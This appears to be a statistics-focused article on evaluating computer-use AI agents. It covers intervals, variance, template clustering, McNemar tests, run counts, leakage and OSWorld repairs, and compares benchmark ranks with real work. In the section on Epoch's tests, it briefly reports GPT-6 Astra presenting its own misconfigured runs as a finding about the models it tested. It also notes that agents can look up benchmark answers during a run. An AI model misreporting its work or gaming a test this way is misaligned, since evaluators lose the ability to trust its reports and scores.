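| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 (108 tasks) | 20.6% | 13.0% to 28.2% | 14.0% to 29.2% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, OSWorld 2.0 (108 tasks) | 2.8% | −0.3% to 5.9% | 0.9% to 7.9% |

The simple interval for Qwen includes negative success rates, which are impossible, and stops too soon at the upper end.

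Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, 20,000 of each size, with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the recorded results thousands of times, also fell short. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did well at every size.

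Miller recommends the simple formula, which is fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions. On OSWorld's 361 tasks, the two intervals differ by less than half a point. The choice of formula matters more on a benchmark of 50 or 100 tasks, or when an evaluator splits a larger benchmark by application.

Neither formula suits partial scores. For those, Miller divides the standard deviation of the task scores by √N. Putting an average partial score into the pass-or-fail formula makes the margin too wide, because partial scores are less spread out than zeros and ones.

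### More runs or more tasks?

Repeating each task reduces only part of the uncertainty. If an agent attempts each of N tasks m times,

variance of the average score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / m) / N.

The between-task variance measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. The within-task variance measures how much its results differ between runs of the same task, and equals the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the agent's chance of passing a given task.

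The earlier example had an agent that always passes 60% of the tasks, never passes 15%, and passes the other 25% half the time. Its average is 72.5%. The between-task variance is 0.60 × 1² + 0.25 × 0.5² − 0.725², or about 0.137, and the within-task variance is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. On 361 tasks, the formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs per task | For new tasks of the same kind | For the same tasks |
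|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1.95 | 0 |

Five runs cut the uncertainty about the agent's success rate on these particular tasks by more than half, but they barely reduce the uncertainty about its success rate on new tasks. Even unlimited runs can't bring the standard error for new tasks below 1.95 points, because the agent would still have attempted only 361 tasks.

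An evaluator who treated the five runs of each task as separate tasks would have 1,805 results and a standard error of 1.05 points, about half the correct figure. Averaging the runs of each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 361 task averages, avoids this mistake.

Lowering the temperature doesn't get around the limit either. Miller considers an agent whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. He supposes that temperature 0 turns every chance above one half into a certain pass and every other chance into a certain fail. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

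Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and measured a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040. These figures give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points with one run per task and 4.2 with five. More runs of the same tasks can't reduce it below 4.1. For a claim about professional work in general, the money for the four extra runs would be better spent on new tasks, provided someone can write them.

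### Intraclass correlation

The same two numbers define the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

intraclass correlation = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance).

This measure is 1 if every task gives the same result each time and 0 if all tasks have the same chance of success. It was 0.69 for the agent in the example, 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and above 0.9 for GPT-6 Astra, which had mixed results on only 2 of 50 OSWorld tasks. As agents become more consistent, we learn less from repeating runs, and the number of tasks matters more.

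*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports intraclass correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, depending on the model and the difficulty level. It proposes that a developer who replaces one part of an agent should trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also improves.

That rule would reject some real improvements. Suppose an agent always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest, so its intraclass correlation is 1. A new version still always passes the first half and now passes each of the others half the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 75%, but its intraclass correlation falls to 0.33. Intraclass correlation also depends on the mix of tasks, since a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard will give a low value even for a fairly steady agent. It is useful for deciding how many runs to make, but pass^k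 is a better measure of reliability.

All of this requires a good estimate of the within-task variance. Many evaluators use the standard deviation of a few full-run scores, which is crude. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, Wang found that an estimate based on the results for each task had a typical error about 22 times smaller. The per-task estimate assumes that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another. If the service running the model is slow for a whole day, results on many tasks get worse together, and only comparing full runs from different days will show it.

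Sediqin and colleagues' data suggest that such shared changes may matter. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two separate rounds with the same settings. In the first, its results moved between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. The second round reused 50 of those tasks. At the same rate, about 13 would have been unstable, but 23 were. Chance and a change in the service could each explain part of the difference.

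### Tasks that share a template

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent, but WebArena's 812 tasks share 241 templates. An agent that can find one customer's last order can probably find another's, so the second task adds little information. Counting it as a full new task makes the usual confidence interval too narrow.

If every template had the same number of tasks, k, and r was the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same template, the standard error would grow by a factor of

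√(1 + (k − 1)r).

WebArena has about 3.4 tasks per template. For an agent that scores 60%, the usual 95% margin of error, which treats tasks as independent, is ±3.4 percentage points. It rises to ±5.0 if the correlation (r) between results on tasks from the same template is 0.5. If tasks from the same template always have the same result, it rises to ±6.2, the same as for a benchmark of 241 independent tasks.

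Miller gives a version that works for templates of any size and needs no separate estimate of r. For each template, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each task's score and adds up the differences. To get the standard error, the evaluator squares these totals, adds them together, takes the square root, and divides the result by N. If an agent tends to pass or fail all of a template's tasks together, the differences add up instead of canceling out, which makes the standard error larger.

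The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the unclustered 0.44. On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, the clustered error was only 10% larger. These studies include no comparable measurement for WebArena, but many of its tasks share templates. *MAG* (2026) split the tasks at random to train and test a web agent, and 159 of the 174 test tasks shared a template with a training task.

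*WebArena Verified* publishes 95% intervals along with its template average. Because that average counts each template as one observation, its standard error can be calculated from the spread of the 241 template scores. For its human test, *WebArena* used one task from each of 170 templates, so no two tasks shared a template, but the sample was smaller.

Task results can be dependent even when the tasks come from different templates. Tasks on one website fail together when the site goes down, and tasks in one application may all need the same awkward menu. An evaluator could group tasks by site or application instead, but there are few such groups, and the correction is unreliable with small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

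### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents often find the same tasks hard, and a comparison can use this. In the following example, A and B each attempt OSWorld's 361 tasks once:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 271 | 30 |
| A fails | 18 | 42 |

A scores 83.4% and B scores 80.1%, a gap of 3.3 points. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.9 points, and the margin of error is 5.6 points.

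But the 271 tasks that both passed and the 42 that both failed can't tell us which agent is better. McNemar's test uses only the 48 tasks on which they differed. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favor one as the other, like the toss of a coin. With b tasks that only A solved and c that only B solved, the test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Here that is 12² / 48 = 3.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The gap isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The exact version of the test, which counts the possible coin-toss outcomes instead of using an approximation, gives 0.11. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests models on designing scientific instruments, uses the exact version throughout because the approximation is unreliable when the agents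 differ on few tasks.

The paired standard error of the gap is 1.9 points, a third less than the unpaired one. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 7.1 points, which is more informative than the p-value because it shows that A could be slightly worse than B or much better.

The same 12-task lead would have been convincing if A alone had solved 14 tasks and B alone 2, because the exact p-value would then be 0.004. Evaluators should therefore publish both counts, not just the difference. For example, when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents plans that had been revised once, the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 15 for GPT-5 and fell by 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only Claude's change was significant. By McNemar's formula, the result must have changed, in either direction, on fewer than 59 tasks for Claude and at least 59 for GPT-5.

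McNemar's test records only a yes or no for each task, so an improvement from one success to two in three runs doesn't count as a change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size and compares the gains with the losses. With clarified instructions, the number of tasks Kimi K2.5 solved in all three runs rose by only 9, which could be due to chance, but the Wilcoxon test detected its many smaller gains.

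Very small tests can detect only huge differences. *EnvOS* (2026) tested computer-use agents on ten pairs of tasks, with and without an added panel. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded once without the panel and nine times with it, and the exact p-value was 0.008. Claude Opus 5 succeeded ten times out of ten both ways. The panel could still affect Opus 5's success rate, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −28 to +28 points.

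Readers can't run a paired test when a leaderboard publishes only totals, but they can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared many pairs of models on question-answering and coding benchmarks. The standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. If the rule holds for computer use, two agents that score about 83% on OSWorld need to be nearly 4 points apart for the difference to stand out from noise. By the same rule, Opus 4.8's lead of 2.4 points over Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 is well within the noise, and its lead of 7.6 points over GPT-5.5 is right at the threshold.

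### How many runs does a 2-point gain need?

An evaluator can work out before a test whether it is large enough. The calculation needs the smallest gain worth detecting, Δ, and the standard deviation between full runs, σ. It also needs the power, which is the chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Bjarnason and colleagues give this formula for a comparison of two agents on a fixed set of tasks:

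runs per agent ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80% power; together they add up to 2.8. In their coding experiments, the median σ was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain with that σ takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)², or about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent.

| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 points (lowest observed) | σ = 1.5 points (median) | σ = 1.8 points (highest observed) |
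|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. Raising the power to 95% increases the 9 runs to 15.

These numbers come from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. A smaller benchmark has a larger σ and needs more runs. If a quarter of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks were unstable, as in the 60/15/25 example, σ would be 2.4 points and detecting a 2-point gain would take 23 runs per agent. At about $72 per task for Opus 4.8, 23 runs of one agent would cost nearly $180,000.

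Even then, the result would apply only to those 108 tasks. Miller's formula for claims about new tasks adds the variance between tasks. In one of his examples, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions even though the scores don't vary between runs. If two agents differ on tasks as often as A and B did in the OSWorld example, detecting a 2-point gain with one run each would take about 2,600 tasks. OSWorld's 361 tasks are enough to detect a gain of about 5.4 points.

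Extra runs help most when agents are inconsistent. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and high run-to-run variation, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For consistent agents such as GPT-6 Astra, the reduction would be much smaller.

### Trying many settings

A p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence of a real difference if it is the lowest of many. Suppose a developer compares 20 new prompts with the original, and none of them actually affects the success rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

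Holm's method corrects for running many tests. With 30 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/30, the next below 0.05/29, and so on until one fails. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), a study of models that help with scientific decisions, compared its model with a rival in 30 paired tests. Its model did significantly better in 28 before the correction and 26 after.

*SudoBench* makes no such correction. It argues that its main claims depend on many results pointing in the same direction, so a few false positives wouldn't change them. That is reasonable if the results are independent, but its tests reuse the same 45 pairs of scenarios, so an unusual set of scenarios could push many of the results the same way.

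Luck also inflates the highest score among many settings, as it does the best of several identical runs. Qwen3-32B's ten runs at temperature 0 in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 22.3%, but the best reached 25.2%. A developer who had tried ten changes that had no effect, with one run each, could have reported the best result as a gain of almost 3 points.

The same thing happens with single tasks. Sediqin and colleagues reran tasks that agents had originally passed. Among the tasks whose results varied, the average score was 0.12 to 0.31 lower than the original, depending on the agent. Scores fell because some of the original passes were lucky, not because the agents had become worse. A developer who tests a new version only on the tasks the old version failed will see the opposite effect and may mistake it for progress.

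### Errors that no interval covers

All these intervals account only for chance, not for a biased checker. In the earlier example, an agent completes 90% of its tasks but scores 81% because the checker rejects one in ten of its correct solutions. On 361 tasks, the Wilson interval for that score runs from 76.6% to 84.7%, which doesn't include the true rate of 90%.

An evaluator who knows the checker's error rates can apply the correction formula given earlier to both ends of the interval. Here, dividing both by 0.9 gives 85.1% to 94.1%. The corrected interval is wider than the original, and it should be wider still because the evaluator will have estimated the checker's error rate from a limited number of reviewed runs.

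## What does a score say about ability, progress and human level?

People completed 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of a revised version two years later. Even with a perfect checker and a narrow confidence interval, these scores would only partly support each of three conclusions: that the agent can work a graphical interface, that agents have improved enormously, and that they now use computers better than people do.

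### Is it computer use if the agent avoids the screen?

Epoch AI sorted OSWorld's 361 tasks by how much of the graphical interface they need. About 15% need only a terminal, the window where a user types commands. In one, the user wants to force-quit a frozen LibreOffice Writer from the command line.

In a further 30% of tasks, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. One such task asks it to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value in the cell above it. The agent has to find out which file is open, but it can do the rest with a few lines of Python.

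These shares limit how precisely a score measures skill with the interface. An agent that scores 83.5% could have passed anywhere from 70% to 100% of the tasks that depend most on the interface. The rate is 70% if it passed every task in both groups, because those tasks supply 45 points and the other 38.5 must come from the remaining 55. It is 100% if all the agent's failures were in the two groups. For an agent that scores 45%, the range is 0% to 82%.

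Epoch AI thinks the terminal tasks belong in a benchmark of broad computer use, and there is a good case for counting the scripted solutions too. Someone who wants blank cells filled doesn't care how the agent edited the spreadsheet, and few customers would forbid scripting, which is faster.

The objection is that a lot of software can't be operated through code. An agent that relies on Python for spreadsheets may do badly in a phone app or a company's expense portal, where it has to find the right button. A higher score may also come entirely from better coding, which a reader could mistake for progress in using the interface. This objection is decisive for claims about clicking and typing, but it hardly matters to a customer who wants an agent to tidy office files.

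The official results only partly separate the two abilities. Yutori's copy lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a group for models that received no accessibility tree and no code actions. But the group is defined by what the scaffold offered, and an agent can still open a terminal with the mouse and type into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to build a table of contacts, although its scaffold included no tool for running code. Epoch did not count how often this happens.

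Evaluators could report a separate success rate for the tasks that need the interface, along with the share of each agent's actions that went through code. OSWorld-MCP (2025) instead gives agents tools that control applications directly and tests how well they combine these tools with clicking.

### Leaked tasks and answers

A public benchmark's instructions, reference files and recorded solutions can end up in a model's training data. OSWorld has been public since April 2024. Anthropic trains its models partly on public web data and gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so its training data could have included OSWorld, although nothing shows that it did. Epoch AI rates the risk as medium.

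How much a leak helps depends on the task. A model that remembers which menu to open still has to find it on the screen, but if the task asks for a number, remembering the number is enough. The "medium price" task described earlier could serve as a test for leaks because its reference answer, 24.93, appears to be wrong. An agent that gives that answer has either made the same mistake as the task's author or seen the answer beforehand.

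Agents with internet access can also look up answers during a run. Evaluators can block the benchmark's pages and search the logs for attempts to reach them. Anthropic uses a blocklist when it tests models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

Blocking pages does not keep benchmark tasks out of training data. To detect that kind of leak, evaluators need similar tasks that have never been public. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written tasks to AI developers, made such an extension of GDPval, a benchmark of professional documents and spreadsheets that tests knowledge work rather than computer use.

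| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |

Fable 5 is last of the five on the public tasks and first on the new ones. The other four could have learned more from the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks could be harder and Fable 5 could cope better with hard tasks. Testing a model trained before the public tasks came out could help tell which is right. If that model also lost 20 points, it would mean the new tasks are harder.

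The legal benchmark mentioned earlier shows no comparable drop. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met every criterion on 19.1% of 1,235 public tasks and on 16.7% of 120 held-out tasks. It met 93.3% of the individual criteria on the held-out tasks, compared with 90.8% on the public ones. The scaffolds and effort settings differed, which could hide a small leak.

### How repairs can look like progress

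Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten of which are impossible, and an agent passes 60 of the other 90. If the maintainers repair the ten tasks and the agent passes them at the same rate, its score rises from 60% to about 67%, even though the agent has not changed. Under the same assumption, a stronger agent that passed 81 of the 90 would gain more, rising from 81% to 90%.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab changed most of OSWorld's instructions and checkers, and more edits followed. Epoch AI warns that such repairs create a false appearance of improvement. It calls changing a benchmark that people expect to stay fixed highly unusual.

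OSWorld 2.0 offers a measured example. Anthropic's partial score for Claude Opus 5 rose from 70.6% to 75.4% when the company reran the model on the August 2026 release of the tasks, with further fixes to the setup and scoring. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% under the same conditions. Comparing Fable 5.1 with the old figure for Opus 5 would mix two changes:

77.9 − 70.6 = (77.9 − 75.4) + (75.4 − 70.6)

7.3 = 2.5 + 4.8

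Only 2.5 of the 7.3 points reflect a difference between the models. The other 4.8, about two-thirds, come from the change in the test and ordinary variation between runs.

Anthropic found some of those faults and reported them to XLANG Lab. Reporting faults improves the benchmark, but a developer mostly finds the ones that its own agents run into. If the fixes pass solutions typical of Claude that were previously marked as failures, they could raise Claude's scores more than those of other models.

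Numbered releases prevent accidental comparisons between versions, but they don't connect an old score to a new one. Evaluators can make that connection by rerunning at least one old agent on each new release, provided that the old model is still available.

Repairs can't explain most of the rise in OSWorld scores since 2024. People completed 267 of the original 369 tasks, so at least those were possible. A pessimistic assumption is that the other 102 were all impossible and that XLANG Lab has since repaired every one. In that case, if Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83.5% of the 267, it would have scored about 60% on the original benchmark. The best agent of 2024 scored 12.2%, so the gain would be 48 points instead of the apparent 71. Those 48 points include the effects of better scaffolds and higher step limits.

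### What does it mean to beat 72%?

The human score comes from the original tasks, while agents now attempt the repaired ones. People would probably score higher on the repaired tasks too. Opus 4.8's 11-point lead over people would disappear if the repairs turned about 41 of the 102 human failures into successes. That is possible, but checking it would require testing people on the repaired tasks.

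The testers were also college students, and Epoch AI suspects that many had to learn programs such as the image editor GIMP as they went. Half of the tasks took them two minutes or less, but a significant number took 15 minutes. An office worker who uses LibreOffice every day might do much better. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on the redesigned websites of *TIMEWARP*, so human scores on computer-use benchmarks aren't always as low as 72%.

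Agents that score above the baseline completed short tasks in common Linux programs more often than those students did. This is an achievement, but most of the tasks take fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and only 5% take more than 50. Passing them is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do a morning's work without supervision.

OSWorld's use of Linux matters less. Most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office, but Epoch AI expects developers to train their agents on those too. If developers concentrate on the more popular software, OSWorld may understate what agents can do with it.

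A comparison of speed should include the time a person needs to find and finish any work the agent left undone. OpenAI simulated response times on OSWorld 2.0 and put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with a median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person. But Astra's partial score was 72.6%, so it didn't complete all of the work.

### The latest scores

The highest score on the revised OSWorld in Yutori's August 2026 copy is 90.2%, for Intelligence-Indeed Agent. R&D World (2026) collected developers' reported scores for their own models, including 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Because so many models score near the top, attention has moved to OSWorld 2.0, the only version in Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1.

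No score on either benchmark seems to be public for the November 2026 models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, goes through the results that Anthropic published at the launch and mentions none. The newest OSWorld 2.0 figures therefore belong to older models:

| System | All checkpoints met | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August tasks with further fixes |
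| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Same |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | Same |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Higher entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset, best effort level |

Steel.dev warns that Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with results under the official settings, because of the modified tasks and scoring. The three Claude models in the first rows can be compared with each other, since Anthropic tested them under the same conditions.

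Comparisons across companies are much weaker. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* calls computer use Astra's clearest technical win, and cites OpenAI's figures of 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. But other published partial scores for Opus 5 include 75.4% and 77.7%, both above Astra's. These scores come from different versions or selections of the tasks, so they don't show that Opus 5 is ahead either. To find out which is ahead, someone would have to run both models on the same release.

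### Do good scores carry over to longer work?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The index gives the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports the July results, which appear here beside the same models' OSWorld scores:

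| Model | OSWorld, revised | OSWorld 2.0, all checkpoints met | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 36.1% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 6.3% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so OSWorld scores give some indication of which of these models is better at longer work, but very little indication of how much of that work they can do. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are 2.5 points apart on OSWorld, but Fable 5 matched the professional on almost twice as many projects. Part of Fable 5's lead on OSWorld 2.0 comes from the later, repaired tasks.

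Longer tasks explain some of the fall in Opus 4.8's score from 83.5% on OSWorld to 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 48 times as long as the median OSWorld task. If each long task consisted of 48 independent two-minute tasks, an agent would need a 97% chance of success on each short task to complete 20.6% of the long ones. With an 83.5% chance, it would complete only about 0.02% of them (0.835⁴⁸). Opus 4.8 does far better than that, perhaps because an agent can correct earlier mistakes and because some of the model's OSWorld failures come from faulty tasks.

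Long tasks also require abilities that short ones barely test. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that agents clicked and coded competently but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. The tasks involved an average of 2.44 applications or services, up from 1.35 in the original.

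Scores on long tasks are rising quickly. Vonk reports that, by Anthropic's own measurements, scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in about two months.

### Do benchmark ranks match real work?

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of tests, which scored each result against the requirements Epoch sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Only some of this work involves operating a screen, so the results are only indirect evidence about computer use.

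Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues consider that a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every task. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In one pilot, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

That tie roughly matched the models' benchmark results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

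In November, index scores no longer matched results on Epoch's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead the index. Those two had roughly equal index scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

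An overall index can hide such differences because strengths in one field offset weaknesses in another. In Lee's figures for the earlier models, Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. A test with more work from one of these fields will favor the model that is stronger in it. Epoch's tasks also come from a single research organization, so the 17 points may not hold elsewhere.

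Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran another test of professional work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. This time a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering. Realistic tests of different jobs can rank models differently, so an employer can't choose a model by looking for the most realistic benchmark.

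Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the result, either. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, scores work against written requirements and also has a panel of models choose between pairs of results. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 met more of the requirements than Claude Opus 5.5 but had a slightly lower rating in the paired comparisons, 1,785 against 1,800. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of the time.

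The earlier models differed more clearly. Fable 5.1 met 61.5% of the requirements and Opus 5 met 57.2%, but Opus 5 led by 77 points on presentation, which means it would win about 61% of comparisons. The judges were models, so human readers might choose differently. A customer who will check and reformat the work anyway has more reason to choose Fable 5.1, but one who plans to send the slides straight to a client may be happier with Opus 5.
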